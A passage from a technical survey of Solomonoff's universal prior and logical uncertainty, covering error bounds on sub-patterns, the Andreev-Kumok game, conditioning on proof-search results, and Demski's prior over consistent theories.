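Lattimore and colleagues join infinitely many strings of this kind, choosing n large enough each time to outweigh the description length of the earlier strings. They then double every bit. Any program that prints part of the undoubled sequence and then nothing more has a counterpart, longer by only a constant number of bits, that stops between the two copies of a bit. So infinitely often, a fixed fraction of M's weight belongs to programs that never print the even bit. Normalised M excludes these programs.

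M can put nearly all of a string's weight on programs that print nothing further, even though the share from halting programs always tends to zero, because a program can stop printing without halting. The program that prints z runs forever, waiting for the estimates to rise, and never indicates that z is complete. A self-delimiting program for z would need to encode the number of steps the procedure takes, which can take about n more bits.

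The failure is mild, since M's probability for the correct even bit on the same sequence always stays above some positive constant. Bauwens and Kuznetsov think that the failure occurs for only some versions of M. Normalising M doesn't make its predictions less computable, because they are only limit-computable either way.

The 2011 paper left three questions open. The first concerned sub-patterns with a random element, where the selected bits follow a computable distribution rather than a function. The second was whether the summed error on the selected bits is at most a constant times K(f), the complexity of the rule. The third was whether the theorem still holds for a partial rule, whose program may run forever instead of returning a blank.

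### How fast the errors shrink

Bauwens and Kuznetsov settled the question about summed error in October 2026. No bound of that kind holds for normalised M, because the sum can be infinite. For one computable sub-pattern, they find infinitely many strings on which the summed error over the selected bits is at least a constant times

log N / log² log N,

where N is the length of the string. This grows very slowly. Apart from the constant, it is about 1 for a million bits and only about 10 for 2^1024 bits.

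The squared errors do have a finite sum. If a program of length k can decide whether a string obeys the rule, that sum is at most a constant times k⁴ · 4^k. Errors of size 1/n show how the squares can have a finite sum when the errors themselves do not. Over the first million positions, these errors add up to about 14.4, and their sum grows without limit, while their squares never add up to more than 1.65. A finite sum of squares still implies that the errors converge to zero, and if the sum is S, at most 100·S predictions can have an error above 0.1.

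However, the bound on squared errors is very large. For a rule of 20 bits, k⁴ · 4^k is about 10^17, whereas the K ln 2 bound for a computable sequence with a 20-bit program is about 14. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether a bound polynomial in k is possible for general sub-patterns. For the plain sum of errors over N bits, they prove an upper bound of a constant times k² · 2^k · log² N · log² log N, which is far above the lower bound.

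### The game behind the proofs

The proofs use a game that Andreev and Kumok devised. Two players, Alice and Bob, play on an infinite binary tree whose nodes are the finite strings. Alice puts weights on nodes. She can raise a weight but never lower it, and the total can't exceed 1. Bob sends one unit of flow down from the root. At every node he may divide the incoming flow between the two branches or hold some of it back for later, but he can't withdraw flow he has already sent. Alice wins if the ratios of her weight to his flow along some branch add up to more than an agreed target. Another version uses the squares of the ratios.

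The weight on a node x represents the weight that M gives to the wrong next bit after x. Bob's flow is a semimeasure. If Bob has a computable winning strategy, we can let Alice's moves follow the rising estimates of M, and M then dominates the resulting flow. This means that M is at least a fixed fraction of Bob's flow everywhere, so the limit on the ratios in the game also limits M's errors. To prove a lower bound, we instead let Bob's moves follow the estimates of M and give Alice the winning strategy.

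A small example from Andreev and Kumok shows why Bob is at a disadvantage. Alice aims for a sum above 1, and begins by putting 1/4 on node 0 and 1/4 on node 00, which lies below it. Her next move depends on how much flow Bob sends to node 0:

| Bob's flow to node 0 | Alice's next move | Sum along a branch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than 1/2 | None needed | More than 1/2 + 1/2 |
| More than 1/2 | 1/2 on node 1 | More than 1, since less than 1/2 of the flow remains for node 1 |
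| Exactly 1/2, all of it sent on to 00 | 1/2 on node 01 | At least 1/4 + 1 |

If Alice had to place all her weight in one move, Bob could keep every sum at or below 1 by dividing his flow in proportion to the weight below each node. He loses because he must commit his flow before seeing all her weight. Andreev and Kumok prove that an oracle for the halting problem would remove this disadvantage by letting him work out the final weights in advance. The slow growth of M's errors thus results from approximating M from below.

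To reach a higher target, Alice repeats a strategy for a lower target s at many nodes in the left half of the tree and keeps the right half as a threat. If Bob sends too much flow to the left, she places her remaining weight on the right, where he has little flow to respond with. In Bauwens and Kuznetsov's version, each round of this construction uses 2^⌈5s⌉ nodes and raises the target by only 2^−⌈4s⌉. Alice therefore needs strings whose length is exponential in the target, so the lower bound grows only about as fast as log N.

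Andreev and Kumok had already proved that the halting shares along some infinite sequence have an infinite sum, and that this sequence can be the membership record of a recursively enumerable set. If we write a 0 after every bit of that sequence, a program that prints a prefix and halts is easy to turn into one that prints the padded prefix followed by a wrong 1. M's summed error on the padding is therefore also infinite, even though the padding is always 0. The theorems of a set of axioms also form a recursively enumerable set, but the proof constructs a special set and does not show that the same result holds for the theorems of any familiar theory.

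### Why the squares have a finite sum

Bob can win when the players add up squares. Suppose he wants to prevent any branch from having C nodes with ratios above 1/C, where C is a whole number. Whenever Alice creates C such nodes on one branch, he pushes just enough extra flow down to the lowest of them to bring one of the ratios back to 1/C. Define the excess of a node as its weight minus 1/C of its flow, or zero if that is negative. A push of size δ lowers the excess of each of the C nodes by δ/C, for a total of δ. Alice's weights can create at most 1 unit of excess in the whole game, so Bob's pushes add up to at most 1 and he never runs out of flow.

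Bob then plays this strategy for the thresholds 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on at the same time. He doesn't have enough flow to use the full amount for each of them, so for threshold 2^−i he intervenes only when i(i+1)2^i nodes on a branch exceed it. This reduces the flow he needs for that threshold to 1/(i(i+1)), and the total over all thresholds is 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1.

So on any branch, fewer than i(i+1)2^i nodes have a ratio between 2^−i and twice that. The squares of these ratios add up to at most 4i(i+1)/2^i, and summing over all i gives at most 32. A few nodes may have ratios above 1, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov handle these with a separate adjustment that raises the total to at most 268. Without squaring, the ratios for each i can add up to as much as 2i(i+1), and the sum of these bounds over all i is infinite.

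The factor 4^k enters when we translate the game back into a statement about M. Bob's strategy depends on the rule, so M may be smaller than his flow by a factor of about 2^k. For a computable sequence, such a factor adds only k bits to the total log loss, because the probabilities of all the bits multiply to give the probability of the string. Here we use only the probabilities of selected bits, which don't multiply to give the string's probability, so the factor applies to every error separately, and squaring it gives 4^k.

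### Classifiers

The bound is much smaller when the data consist of inputs and labels. A classifier is a computable function that labels every string 0 or 1. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that if a k-bit program computes the classifier within a fixed computable time limit, then for any list of inputs, the squared errors on the labels add up to at most a constant times k³ log⁴ k. The constant depends on the time limit. For k = 20, k³ log⁴ k is about 3 million, compared with 10^17 for a general sub-pattern.

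The theorem holds for any inputs, which is useful when they are complicated. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour films. The rule is simple, but any realistic distribution over video files would take a very long program to describe. The usual bound for random sources would also include the length of that program.

The proof adapts an old method called the halving algorithm. Suppose one of seven candidate classifiers is correct. A learner that always predicts the majority's label makes at most two mistakes, because the first mistake leaves at most three candidates and the second leaves at most one. In general, with fewer than 2^k candidates, the learner makes fewer than k mistakes.

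Bauwens and Kuznetsov apply this idea to the tree. The first part of the tree follows the majority's label at every step, for all inputs. Wherever the correct labels leave this part, fewer than half of the candidates remain, and a new part begins that follows their majority. This divides the tree into k collections of such parts, and the true sequence has at most one unbroken stretch in each collection. Bob can then play k games instead of 2^k and divide his flow among them. His strategy covers all classifiers of up to k bits at once, so its description hardly depends on which one is correct, and the factor 2^k shrinks to a power of log k. The time limit makes the list of candidates computable, since one can assign a default label whenever a program takes too long.

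The construction works because all classifiers predict at the same positions, after each input. Two general sub-patterns may predict bits at different positions, in which case there is no majority to follow.

The plain sum of errors can still grow without limit, even for the classifier that labels every input 0. One can avoid this by not assigning probabilities to the inputs. *On-Line Probability, Complexity and Randomness* (Chernov, Shen and colleagues, 2008) develops a suitable theory for processes in which a probability distribution controls only some of the events, while for the others we know only what is possible. Online algorithmic probability gives a value to each list of inputs and labels. This value stays the same when a new input arrives, and is divided only among the possible labels for that input.

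With this predictor, Bauwens and Kuznetsov recover the familiar bound of k ln 2 plus a constant on the total error on the labels. A program for the classifier now receives the inputs instead of printing them, so it contributes at least 2^−k to every list of correct labels, whatever the inputs. Inputs leave the value unchanged, so the value of the whole list is the product of the label probabilities, and the simple logarithm argument works again. Under M, by contrast, every unpredictable input reduces the weight of the true history, and programs that print a wrong label can at times make up a noticeable share of the remaining weight.

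### Sentences as inputs and truth values as labels

Neither paper applies its theorems to mathematical sentences, so what follows is an inference from their results. Let each input be a sentence in a self-delimiting code, and let its label be its truth value. The sentences may then arrive in any order. A mathematician could choose them, or they could arrive as a proof search settles them.

The classifier theorem applies to Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the whole numbers with addition but without multiplication. This theory can express claims such as "every number is even or odd". Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that an algorithm can decide all of its sentences, so no sentence is independent and the rule is total. Known algorithms also run within a computable time limit, which is triply exponential in the length of the sentence. Normalised M's probabilities for the correct truth values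 therefore converge to 1, with a finite sum of squared errors, whatever order the sentences arrive in.

The bound is large. If the decision procedure took 10,000 bits, k³ log⁴ k would be about 3 × 10^16, not counting an unknown constant. Online algorithmic probability would have a summed error of at most about 6,900 plus a constant, so it is the better choice if the aim is to judge sentences and not to predict which ones people will ask about.

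In Peano arithmetic, the obvious rule is to search for a proof or a disproof of the sentence. This rule is partial, because the search never ends if the sentence is independent. The classifier theorem doesn't apply, because no total rule gives the right answer for all provable and disprovable sentences.

Some guarantees still hold if the axioms settle every sentence in the list. Lattimore and colleagues extend their theorem to partial rules that halt on every prefix of the actual sequence, even if they run forever on other strings. Their example is a list of programs that each print at least one bit, where each program is followed by the first bit of its output. A list of settled sentences has the same structure, because the search for a proof or disproof always ends, so normalised M's probabilities for the correct answers converge to 1. The bound for online algorithmic probability also holds,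 because its proof requires the program to halt only on the inputs that actually arrive. The summed error is at most 0.69 times the length in bits of the proof-search program, plus a constant.

Neither guarantee applies if the label is 1 for theorems and 0 for everything else, and infinitely many independent sentences appear. The proof search can still predict the 1s, but it runs forever on an independent sentence when it should return a blank. Lattimore and colleagues discuss a close analogue, the sequence that records which programs halt. A partial rule can predict the 1s in that sequence by running each program, but no total rule can predict them while returning a blank for every 0, because that would solve the halting problem.

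Their proof fails for such a rule, because one can no longer find the first bit that contradicts it. They suspect that the theorem is also false for such a rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov assume throughout that a program can decide the rule, so their bounds do not settle the question.

Counting theorems helps somewhat if the sentences come in list order, because M's total error on n provability bits then grows only about as fast as log n. If their order is unpredictable, a program that prints the data must also describe that order. The resulting bound limits only M's combined loss on the sentences and their labels, so nearly all of the loss it allows could fall on the labels.

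## Updating the universal prior on theorems as they are proved

A proof search settles sentences out of order, while the error bounds for M assume that the learner receives the bits in order. In the LessWrong post *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, cousin_it (2018) proposed updating M on each sentence when the search settles it, but retracted the argument after a reader found a gap in it. The comments include two small examples of Bayesian mixtures that never learn an obvious pattern.

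### Conditioning on scattered bits

M assigns weights to whole sequences, so one can condition it on a fact such as "the seventh bit is 1" without knowing the first six bits. To do so, one drops the programs that don't print 1 as their seventh bit and rescales the remaining weights.

Suppose a learner using the earlier toy machine, with outputs 1111…, 1010…, 110110… and 11, finds out only that bit 3 is 1. Programs 0 and 10 fit this fact, but program 110 prints a 0 there and program 111 never prints a third bit. Conditioning on the fact raises the weights of programs 0 and 10 from 1/2 and 1/4 to 2/3 and 1/3. The probability that bit 2 is 1 falls from 3/4 to 2/3, and the probability that bit 4 is 1 rises from 5/8 to 2/3.

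In the proposal, the facts come from a proof search in Peano arithmetic. The learner conditions M on "bit N is 1" when the search proves sentence N, and on "bit N is 0" when the search disproves it. M then gives new probabilities for all the other sentences.

The probability of every theorem trivially reaches 1 once the search finds a proof. More importantly, cousin_it expected M to assign high probability to theorems long before then, based on regularities in the settled bits. One such regularity might be a computable set of sentences that are all provable, however long their proofs are. Another might be the rule that B is provable whenever A and "A implies B" are. cousin_it did not aim for convergence on independent sentences, and dismissed many of them in the post as "basically hallucinations".

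In *Logical Prior Probability*, Demski (2012) had already described this as the obvious approach and given two reasons against it. One is that nothing in M identifies the bits as sentences, so even after an update on A, M gives some probability to "not A", where logic requires zero.

The other reason is that M's programs print their bits in order, and no program can settle all the sentences in order. If a program waits for a proof or disproof of sentence 12 before it prints bit 12, and sentence 12 is independent, it never prints another bit. Demski considers a mixture of programs that instead print pairs in any order, where the pair (40, 1) sets bit 40 to 1. The mixture can then include a plain proof search as a hypothesis, which leaves the bits for independent sentences blank.

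The definition of the prior must also specify what happens when a program prints (40, 1) and later (40, 0). Keeping the earliest pair gives the least expressive prior of this kind, and discarding the whole program gives a more expressive one. Keeping the latest pair gives the most expressive prior, but no computation can approximate it.

cousin_it doubted that these problems were real, since M might learn the logical relations between sentences from the data.

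### Relations between two future bits

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked which results cousin_it was relying on. The theorem of Lattimore and colleagues covers only predictions of the next bit, given all the bits before it. Suppose a computable rule makes two future bits, i and j, equal, with i coming first. The theorem implies that normalised M will predict bit j correctly after seeing every bit before it, including i. As far as Kosoy knew, nobody had proved that M gives the two bits the same probability while both are still unknown.

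M's present probability for bit j is an average over the two possible values of bit i. One of those values will never occur, and the theorem doesn't restrict M's predictions after it. For example, suppose both bits are actually 0, and M assigns probability 1/2 to bit i being 1. After a 0 at bit i, M would assign probability 1 to bit j being 0, as the theorem requires. If M would do the same after a 1, it now assigns probability 0 to bit j being 1, although it assigns probability 1/2 to bit i being 1.

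This gap is serious because logic consists largely of relations between sentences. A reasoner who has settled neither A nor "not A" should still give them probabilities that add up to 1. In a list that puts shorter sentences first, "not A" comes after A, so the theorem applies to "not A" only once the learner has the truth value of A and of every sentence in between.

The rule that derives B from A and "A implies B" fits the theorem even less well. B is shorter than "A implies B", so it comes earlier in the list. Mathematicians use the rule to derive B, but a learner that reads the list in order sees A and B first and can use the rule only to predict "A implies B".

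Kosoy added that the theorem did not cover rules with a random element and gave no convergence rate. Bauwens and Kuznetsov have since supplied rates. Kosoy thinks the main advantages of logical induction, a method that combines the bets of many traders, are its ability to handle fully general patterns and its limits on computation.

In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) proves a theorem about relations among the next m bits, for any fixed m. If a computable rule makes two of those bits equal, the predictor's probability that they are equal converges to 1, so the difference between their separate probabilities converges to 0. The theorem applies to a relative of M, discussed below, which receives every bit in order. It is still too weak for logic, because the distance between A and "not A" in the list of sentences eventually exceeds any fixed m. Adding one symbol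 to a sentence multiplies its position in the list by roughly the number of symbols in the alphabet.

### A proof search with coin tosses

Another commenter, Wei Dai, doubted that the proposal would be useful even if M did learn. He described a short program that searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic up to a length of, say, 10^100. The program then prints a 1 for each sentence it has proved, a 0 for each sentence it has disproved, and the result of a coin toss for every other sentence. No real search will reach that limit, so the program fits every update the learner will make. Dai found it hard to think of comparably short programs that would do as well, apart from variants with other length limits. Such programs would therefore hold almost all the weight after updating (the posterior).

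This program supports cousin_it's position in one respect. Suppose the program is 1,000 bits long, not counting the coin tosses. It gives probability 1 to the whole record of updates, so by dominance M's total log loss on the sentences, measured as the search settles each one, is at most 1,000 bits. This bound holds whatever order the updates arrive in, even if the search settles a billion sentences.

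M would thus assign high probability to most theorems just before the search proved them, as cousin_it expected. But M could do this without detecting patterns among theorems, because it already includes the result of a much longer proof search. cousin_it hoped to use a computable approximation of M, but Dai's program contributes nothing to an approximation until the search up to 10^100 has finished.

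The updates also don't favor programs that guess better about unsettled sentences, because M receives only settled ones. A program longer than Dai's could perform the same search but, instead of tossing a coin, give a probability of 1/10 to any unsettled claim that a digit of π is a 7. Every sentence in the data has a proof or disproof short enough for both programs to find, so both give it the same probability, and the longer program never makes up for its lower starting weight.

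Dai suggested updating M on a human mathematician's probability estimates instead, but worried that the posterior might eventually just pick out that particular human from the space of all programs.

cousin_it accepted that slow programs would probably dominate and replied that the interesting question was whether the approach worked at all. If it did, one could replace M with a method that favours fast programs, such as the speed prior. Charlie Steiner pointed out that a preference for speed alone leads to a lookup table, which is a program that simply stores the answers. For N sentences, the table's length is proportional to N. The shortest general program needs only about log N bits, but its running time grows faster than any computable function. If one adds a penalty for length to a penalty for time, the table therefore wins in the end, unless the length penalty grows extremely fast or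 the time penalty extremely slowly.

### A true hypothesis whose probability never rises

The retracted argument assumed that a hypothesis's probability must rise to 1 if the prior gives it nonzero probability and all the data agree with it. While checking Kosoy's objection, cousin_it found a counterexample.

The prior is an equal mixture of two hypotheses. Under hypothesis E, all even bits are 0 and the odd bits are coin tosses. Under hypothesis O, all odd bits are 0 and the even bits are coin tosses. The statement "all even bits are 0" starts with probability 1/2, because it is certain under E and has probability zero under O. The learner then receives only zeros forever, all of which agree with the statement.

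| Bit | Probability of 0 under E | Probability of 0 under O | Probability of 0 under the mixture | Weight of E afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Bayesian updating compares hypotheses by how well they predict the data as a whole. E and O both have a log loss of one bit per pair of bits, so their weights return to their starting values after every pair. The probability that all even bits are 0 therefore alternates between 1/2 and 1/3 forever, and the mixture never gives the next even bit more than a 2/3 chance of being 0.

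A theorem of Paul Lévy guarantees that the probability of such a statement converges to 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, except on a set of sequences that has prior probability zero. Here, the sequence of all zeros is in that set. Adding a hypothesis that predicts only zeros would fix the mixture, even with a starting weight of one in a million. Its weight would double relative to E and O with every pair, so after 20 pairs it would have about half of the total weight.

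M contains a program that prints only zeros, so the example doesn't show that M fails. cousin_it would have been surprised if M failed this way on computable hypotheses, but could not find a proof that it doesn't. The theorem of Lattimore and colleagues shows that the normalised M doesn't fail this way on rules that determine the next bit.

### False bets at no lasting cost

In the same discussion, Scott Garrabrant gives the example of a sequence in which every even bit is 1 and the odd bits follow no computable rule. Hypothesis R gives probability 1 to a 1 on every even bit and treats the odd bits as coin tosses. A second hypothesis, H, is uncomputable and predicts every odd bit correctly. H agrees with R on most even bits but occasionally gives a 90% probability to a 0.

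Each odd bit doubles the ratio of H's weight to R's. A false bet divides that ratio by 10, because H gives the true bit a probability of 0.1 and R gives it 1. Four odd bits multiply the ratio by 16, which more than offsets one false bet, so H can then make another.

Suppose H starts with a thousandth of R's weight. After 20 odd bits, the ratio of H's weight to R's is about 1,049. If H then makes a false bet on an even bit, the ratio falls to about 105, and the mixture gives the true bit a probability of only about 0.10. Four odd bits later the ratio is 1,678, higher than before the bet. H can repeat this forever, so the mixture never converges on the even bits, although R predicts them perfectly from the start. Garrabrant describes H as gaining trust on the odd bits and using it up on the even ones.

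Judged by log loss, the measure that Bayesian updating uses, the mixture should favor H. In each cycle of four odd bits and one false bet, H's log loss is 3.3 bits and R's is 4. But someone who wants to predict only the even bits would do better with R. A mathematician could be in the same position, with a simple rule for one class of sentences and no rule for the sentences in between.

### Bayesian updating or the choice of hypotheses

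cousin_it asked whether this was a complaint about Bayesian updating in general, and offered a version that works against any prior P. Choose a sequence whose even bits are all 1 and whose odd bits are always the value that P considers less likely. Then mix P in equal parts with a hypothesis that predicts every odd bit correctly but treats the even bits as coin tosses.

On each odd bit, P assigns the true bit probability at most 1/2, while the added hypothesis assigns it 1. On each even bit, P assigns the true bit at most 1, and the added hypothesis assigns it 1/2. The added hypothesis therefore has at least half of the weight after every pair, and at least 2/3 just before every even bit. The mixture's probability for the true even bit never exceeds 2/3 · 1/2 + 1/3 · 1 = 2/3. If P is normalised M, its probability for the true even bits would converge to 1, but adding a hypothesis that predicts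 the odd bits perfectly prevents the mixture's probability from doing so.

Garrabrant agreed that it was a complaint about Bayes, but only for cases where "the real world is probability 0 in your prior". Mathematics is such a case for M, since M gives positive probability to an infinite sequence only if some program computes it. The condition is slightly too broad, though. Any particular infinite sequence of coin tosses also has probability zero, but M still predicts typical ones well because the mixture contains the fair-coin distribution, which is right about every bit. The trouble in these examples arises when no single hypothesis in the mixture is right about all the bits.

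Garrabrant said that logical induction is designed for this situation. If a hypothesis predicts well on one sub-pattern, the combined predictions converge on that sub-pattern, even if one adds uncomputable hypotheses such as H. cousin_it was not ready to give up Bayes, arguing that any good method should be at least approximately Bayesian, and asked for a simple description of where logical induction departs from it, which Garrabrant did not have. Kosoy compared the method's starting weights on traders to a prior, but said that they are not a real prior because several traders may matter for understanding the same environment.

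Garrabrant also argued that if M does learn sub-patterns, this must be due to closure properties of its class of hypotheses, not to how Bayes's rule combines the hypotheses. A class is closed in the relevant sense if it contains every hypothesis that follows a given rule on some bits and copies the mixture's predictions on the rest.

In Garrabrant's example, the copying hypothesis would predict a 1 on every even bit and copy the mixture on the odd bits, so the two could differ in log loss only on the even bits. If the copying hypothesis had a weight of 2^−20, dominance would limit the mixture's total loss on the even bits to 20 bits. When H has nearly all the weight, a false bet adds about 3.3 bits to the mixture's loss, so this could happen at most six times.

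M's class isn't closed in this way, because M's predictions are only limit-computable and a program cannot copy them. Kusum uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that use the oracle. It answers at random when any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Programs with access to the oracle can compute the predictions of a universal mixture over all such programs, so their class contains a copying hypothesis for every total computable rule.

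By Kusum's inequality, the total log loss on the bits that a rule determines is then at most the length of the rule's program plus a constant, whatever the other bits are. This is the usual K ln 2 bound applied only to selected bits. Normalised M has no such bound, because its summed error on a sub-pattern can be infinite.

Chiang and Wyeth, in *Sleeping experts in the reflective Solomonoff prior*, had reached a related bound for experts that each predict one stretch of a sequence. They argue that ordinary M satisfies only a weak version of this bound, but they do not prove that it fails the full version.

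These results support Garrabrant's view that closure matters. They also support cousin_it to some extent, because Kusum's predictor still uses ordinary Bayesian conditioning. But cousin_it's construction works against any prior, including Kusum's. Mixing Kusum's predictor in equal parts with a hypothesis that has the odd bits built in would destroy the predictor's guarantee, so a Bayesian needs to close the class again each time they add such a hypothesis.

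Kusum's predictor also needs its bits in list order, but a proof search doesn't produce them in that order. The order of proofs can greatly affect a Bayesian reasoner's beliefs. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (Demski, 2018) represents a mathematician's beliefs by a computable probability distribution and shows that someone who chooses which theorems to prove can push the probability of many sentences up or down as far as they like. A later post, *An Untrollable Mathematician*, describes a prior that avoids this problem. The prior's probabilities become fully coherent in the limit as long as the learner eventually receives every logical truth, in any order.

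## Simplicity priors over whole theories

A prior can build in the logical relations between sentences, which M would otherwise have to learn, by assigning simplicity weights to whole theories. A theory is a consistent set of sentences, and the prior favours theories with short axioms. Demski proposed such a prior in 2012. It obeys the laws of logic exactly, but no program can compute it.

### Drawing a theory at random

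Demski starts with a random grammar that writes one sentence at a time. The grammar chooses each symbol with a fixed probability, so long sentences are rarer than short ones. Let μ(φ) be the probability that a single draw produces the sentence φ. The process then repeats three steps forever:

1. Draw a sentence from the grammar.
2. Discard it if it contradicts the axioms or the sentences kept so far.
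3. Otherwise, keep it.

The prior probability P(φ) is the chance that the process eventually keeps φ. Every sentence eventually comes up. If the process discards φ, the sentences it has already kept imply "not φ", so it will keep "not φ" when that comes up. The finished theory therefore contains exactly one of φ and "not φ".

As a small example, take a language with only four sentences: A, B, "not A" and "not B". A draw produces A and B with probability 1/3 each, and the longer negations with probability 1/6 each. Suppose it is an axiom that A and B are not both true. A might be the statement that a certain digit is a 3, and B the statement that it is a 7.

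| First sentence | Probability | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1/3 | Only "not B" is possible |
| B | 1/3 | Only "not A" is possible |
| not A | 1/6 | B with probability 2/3, "not B" with probability 1/3 |
| not B | 1/6 | A with probability 2/3, "not A" with probability 1/3 |

So P(A) = 1/3 + 1/6 · 2/3 = 4/9. P(B) is also 4/9, and the probability that both are false is 1/9. Without the axiom, A and B would each have probability 2/3, because each is twice as likely as its negation to come up first.

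### What the prior gains

Demski proves that P is a coherent assignment. A theorem never contradicts anything in a consistent theory, so the process is certain to keep it eventually. A sentence whose negation is a theorem gets probability zero. If A implies B, the process can never add "not B" to a theory that contains A, so B is at least as probable as A. In the example, A and B exclude each other, and P(A) and P(B) add up to 8/9, the probability of "A or B", as coherence requires.

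The prior also assigns probabilities to independent sentences. If the process starts from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, it eventually accepts either "Peano arithmetic is consistent" or its negation, and both have a positive probability. In general, P(φ) is at least μ(φ) for every sentence φ consistent with the axioms, because φ could be the first sentence drawn. A Bayesian can therefore come to believe any such sentence, given enough evidence. By the same reasoning, a theory with several axioms has a probability of at least the product of their μ values.

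Demski conjectured a link between this prior and M. One can write a bit sequence as a sentence of logic and use the sentence's probability as a prediction. Demski compared this method with the mixture of programs that print bits in any order and drop out if they contradict themselves, and expected each prior to need at most a constant multiple of the evidence that the other needs. This is weaker than dominance, which allows only a constant number of extra bits. If the multiple were 3 and one predictor had a total log loss of 1,000 bits, the other could lose up to 3,000 bits plus a constant.

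A later version of the prior draws programs that print lists of sentences, instead of drawing the sentences one by one. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that this version does not predict ordinary data as well as M does, but its proof is only a sketch, with an acknowledged gap at the end.

### Why no program can calculate it

The second step of the process requires knowing whether a set of sentences is consistent, which no program can determine in general. Demski therefore estimates P(A) by sampling over many passes. In each pass, a program draws sentences until A or "not A" turns up, and after each draw it spends t steps looking for a contradiction. If it finds one, it removes the latest sentence. The next pass uses a larger t. Undetected contradictions become rarer as t grows, so the share of passes that end with A converges to P(A). This makes P limit-computable, but the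 program gives no bound on the error of its current estimate.

A different prior would not avoid the problem, because no coherent assignment for a consistent theory containing arithmetic is computable. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* explains that the theorems and refutable sentences of such a theory are recursively inseparable, which means that no program that always halts can answer yes to every theorem and no to every refutable sentence.

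To see why, suppose a program could calculate a coherent P to any accuracy. Another program, Q, could then estimate P(φ) to within 1/4 and answer yes if the estimate was above 1/2. Since theorems have probability one and refutable sentences have probability zero, Q would separate them.

We can now write a program D that runs Q on the sentence "D prints 1", then prints 0 if Q answers yes and 1 if Q answers no. A standard construction lets a program refer to its own text. D always halts, and arithmetic can prove what any halting program prints. If Q answers yes, arithmetic refutes the sentence, so Q should have answered no. If Q answers no, arithmetic proves the sentence, so Q should have answered yes. Q is wrong in both cases, so a computable P cannot exist.

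The argument uses only the probabilities of theorems and refutable sentences, so one has to weaken the logic; giving up the other laws of probability would not help. In *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, Hahn considers a mathematician who keeps a finite set of sentences in mind and whose beliefs must respect only the proofs that stay within this set. This makes Demski's process computable, though Hahn doubts that anyone could run it quickly.

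Hahn also reports an objection by Paul Christiano that applies even with unlimited computing power. Suppose the axioms say that exactly nine of ten otherwise unrelated sentences are true, and each sentence is as likely to come up as its negation. The first of the ten that the process settles is false with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4 and the third with probability 1/8. But nothing distinguishes the ten sentences from one another, so each should be false with probability 1/10.

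Short sentences tend to come up first, so their probabilities are distorted most. If there are 10^100 sentences, exactly 90% of them true, the process flips a fair coin for each of about the first 2 · 10^99 before it runs out of false ones. The short sentences therefore keep a probability of about 0.5 rather than 0.9. Hahn describes the prior as extremely confident that short statements are counterexamples to broad statistical trends.

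### Learning a universal statement from its instances

Demski's prior has another weakness, with claims such as "all ravens are black". Ideally, the probability of such a claim would approach one as more ravens turn out to be black. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) lists this among its criteria for probabilities on sentences. The probabilities should also fit what the reasoner already knows, agree with ordinary deduction when everything known is certain, and allow Bayesian learning.

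Hutter and colleagues turn the list into two conditions on a coherent assignment. The Gaifman condition requires the probability of "every x has property B" to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n named objects all have B. The Cournot condition requires a sentence to have positive probability if it is true in at least one separating model, which is a model where every false universal statement has a counterexample with a name in the language.

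The connection with learning is a short calculation. "All ravens are black" implies that the first n are black, so

P(all are black | first n are black) = P(all are black) / P(first n are black).

Suppose the claim starts with probability 0.01. The ratio converges to one if the denominator falls to 0.01 as n grows, but it never exceeds 0.2 if the denominator falls only to 0.05. Hutter and colleagues prove that an assignment can learn every universal statement with a separating model if and only if it meets both conditions.

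They also prove that such an assignment exists. They list all the sentences that have a separating model and pick one such model for each. The model for the i-th sentence gets weight 1/(i(i+1)), and these weights add up to one. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the models in which it is true. If the list puts shorter sentences first, the assignment also favours simple theories.

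The result depends on the prior giving weight to universal statements from the start. If a prior instead treats the colour of each raven as a separate coin toss, then after a million black ravens, the next one still has probability 1/2 of being black, and the probability that some raven is not black is still 1.

Demski's prior meets the Cournot condition but not the Gaifman condition. The process can keep these three sentences:

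- 0 has property B.
- If n has B, then so does n + 1.
- Something lacks B.

Without an axiom of induction for B, the three sentences are consistent, because the thing that lacks B may be an extra "number" that no numeral names. The process builds a theory containing all three with positive probability. No number of instances rules this theory out, so the probability of "everything has B" stays below some limit less than one. Demski acknowledged this shortcoming and remarked that it fits the semantics of first-order logic. Any prior that gives every consistent sentence a positive probability has the same shortcoming, since the Gaifman condition would give the three sentences together a probability of zero.

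The criteria of Hutter and colleagues suit uncertainty about ravens, but one of them, the Gaifman condition, is too strong for unproved theorems because it leaves no uncertainty about the whole numbers. Each instance of Goldbach's conjecture, such as "100 is the sum of two primes", is a finite calculation that the axioms settle. If all the instances are true, any finite number of them have a joint probability of one, and the condition then gives the whole conjecture probability one. If the conjecture is false, it gets probability zero. Repeating the argument for sentences with more quantifiers shows that every truth of arithmetic gets probability one, including those the axioms cannot prove.

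Such an assignment isn't even limit-computable. A weaker requirement is to give probability one to every true Π1 statement. A Π1 statement, such as Goldbach's conjecture, says that every number passes some finite check. A Π2 statement says that for every number n there is a number m that passes a check together with n. An example is the claim that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. MIRI's *New report* (2014) presents a theorem of Will Sawin and Demski that if a coherent, limit-computable assignment gives every true Π1 statement probability one, it gives some true Π2 statements probabilities arbitrarily close to zero.

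The reason resembles the inseparability argument. If a Π2 statement is false, it fails for some number n, and "no m works for n" is then a true Π1 statement, which has probability one. So every false Π2 statement gets probability zero. If every true Π2 statement had a probability above 0.01, the estimates would eventually distinguish the true from the false. But no limit-computable method can distinguish them for all Π2 statements. Demski's prior avoids the problem by leaving some true Π1 statements below probability one.

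### Manipulation by a choice of proofs

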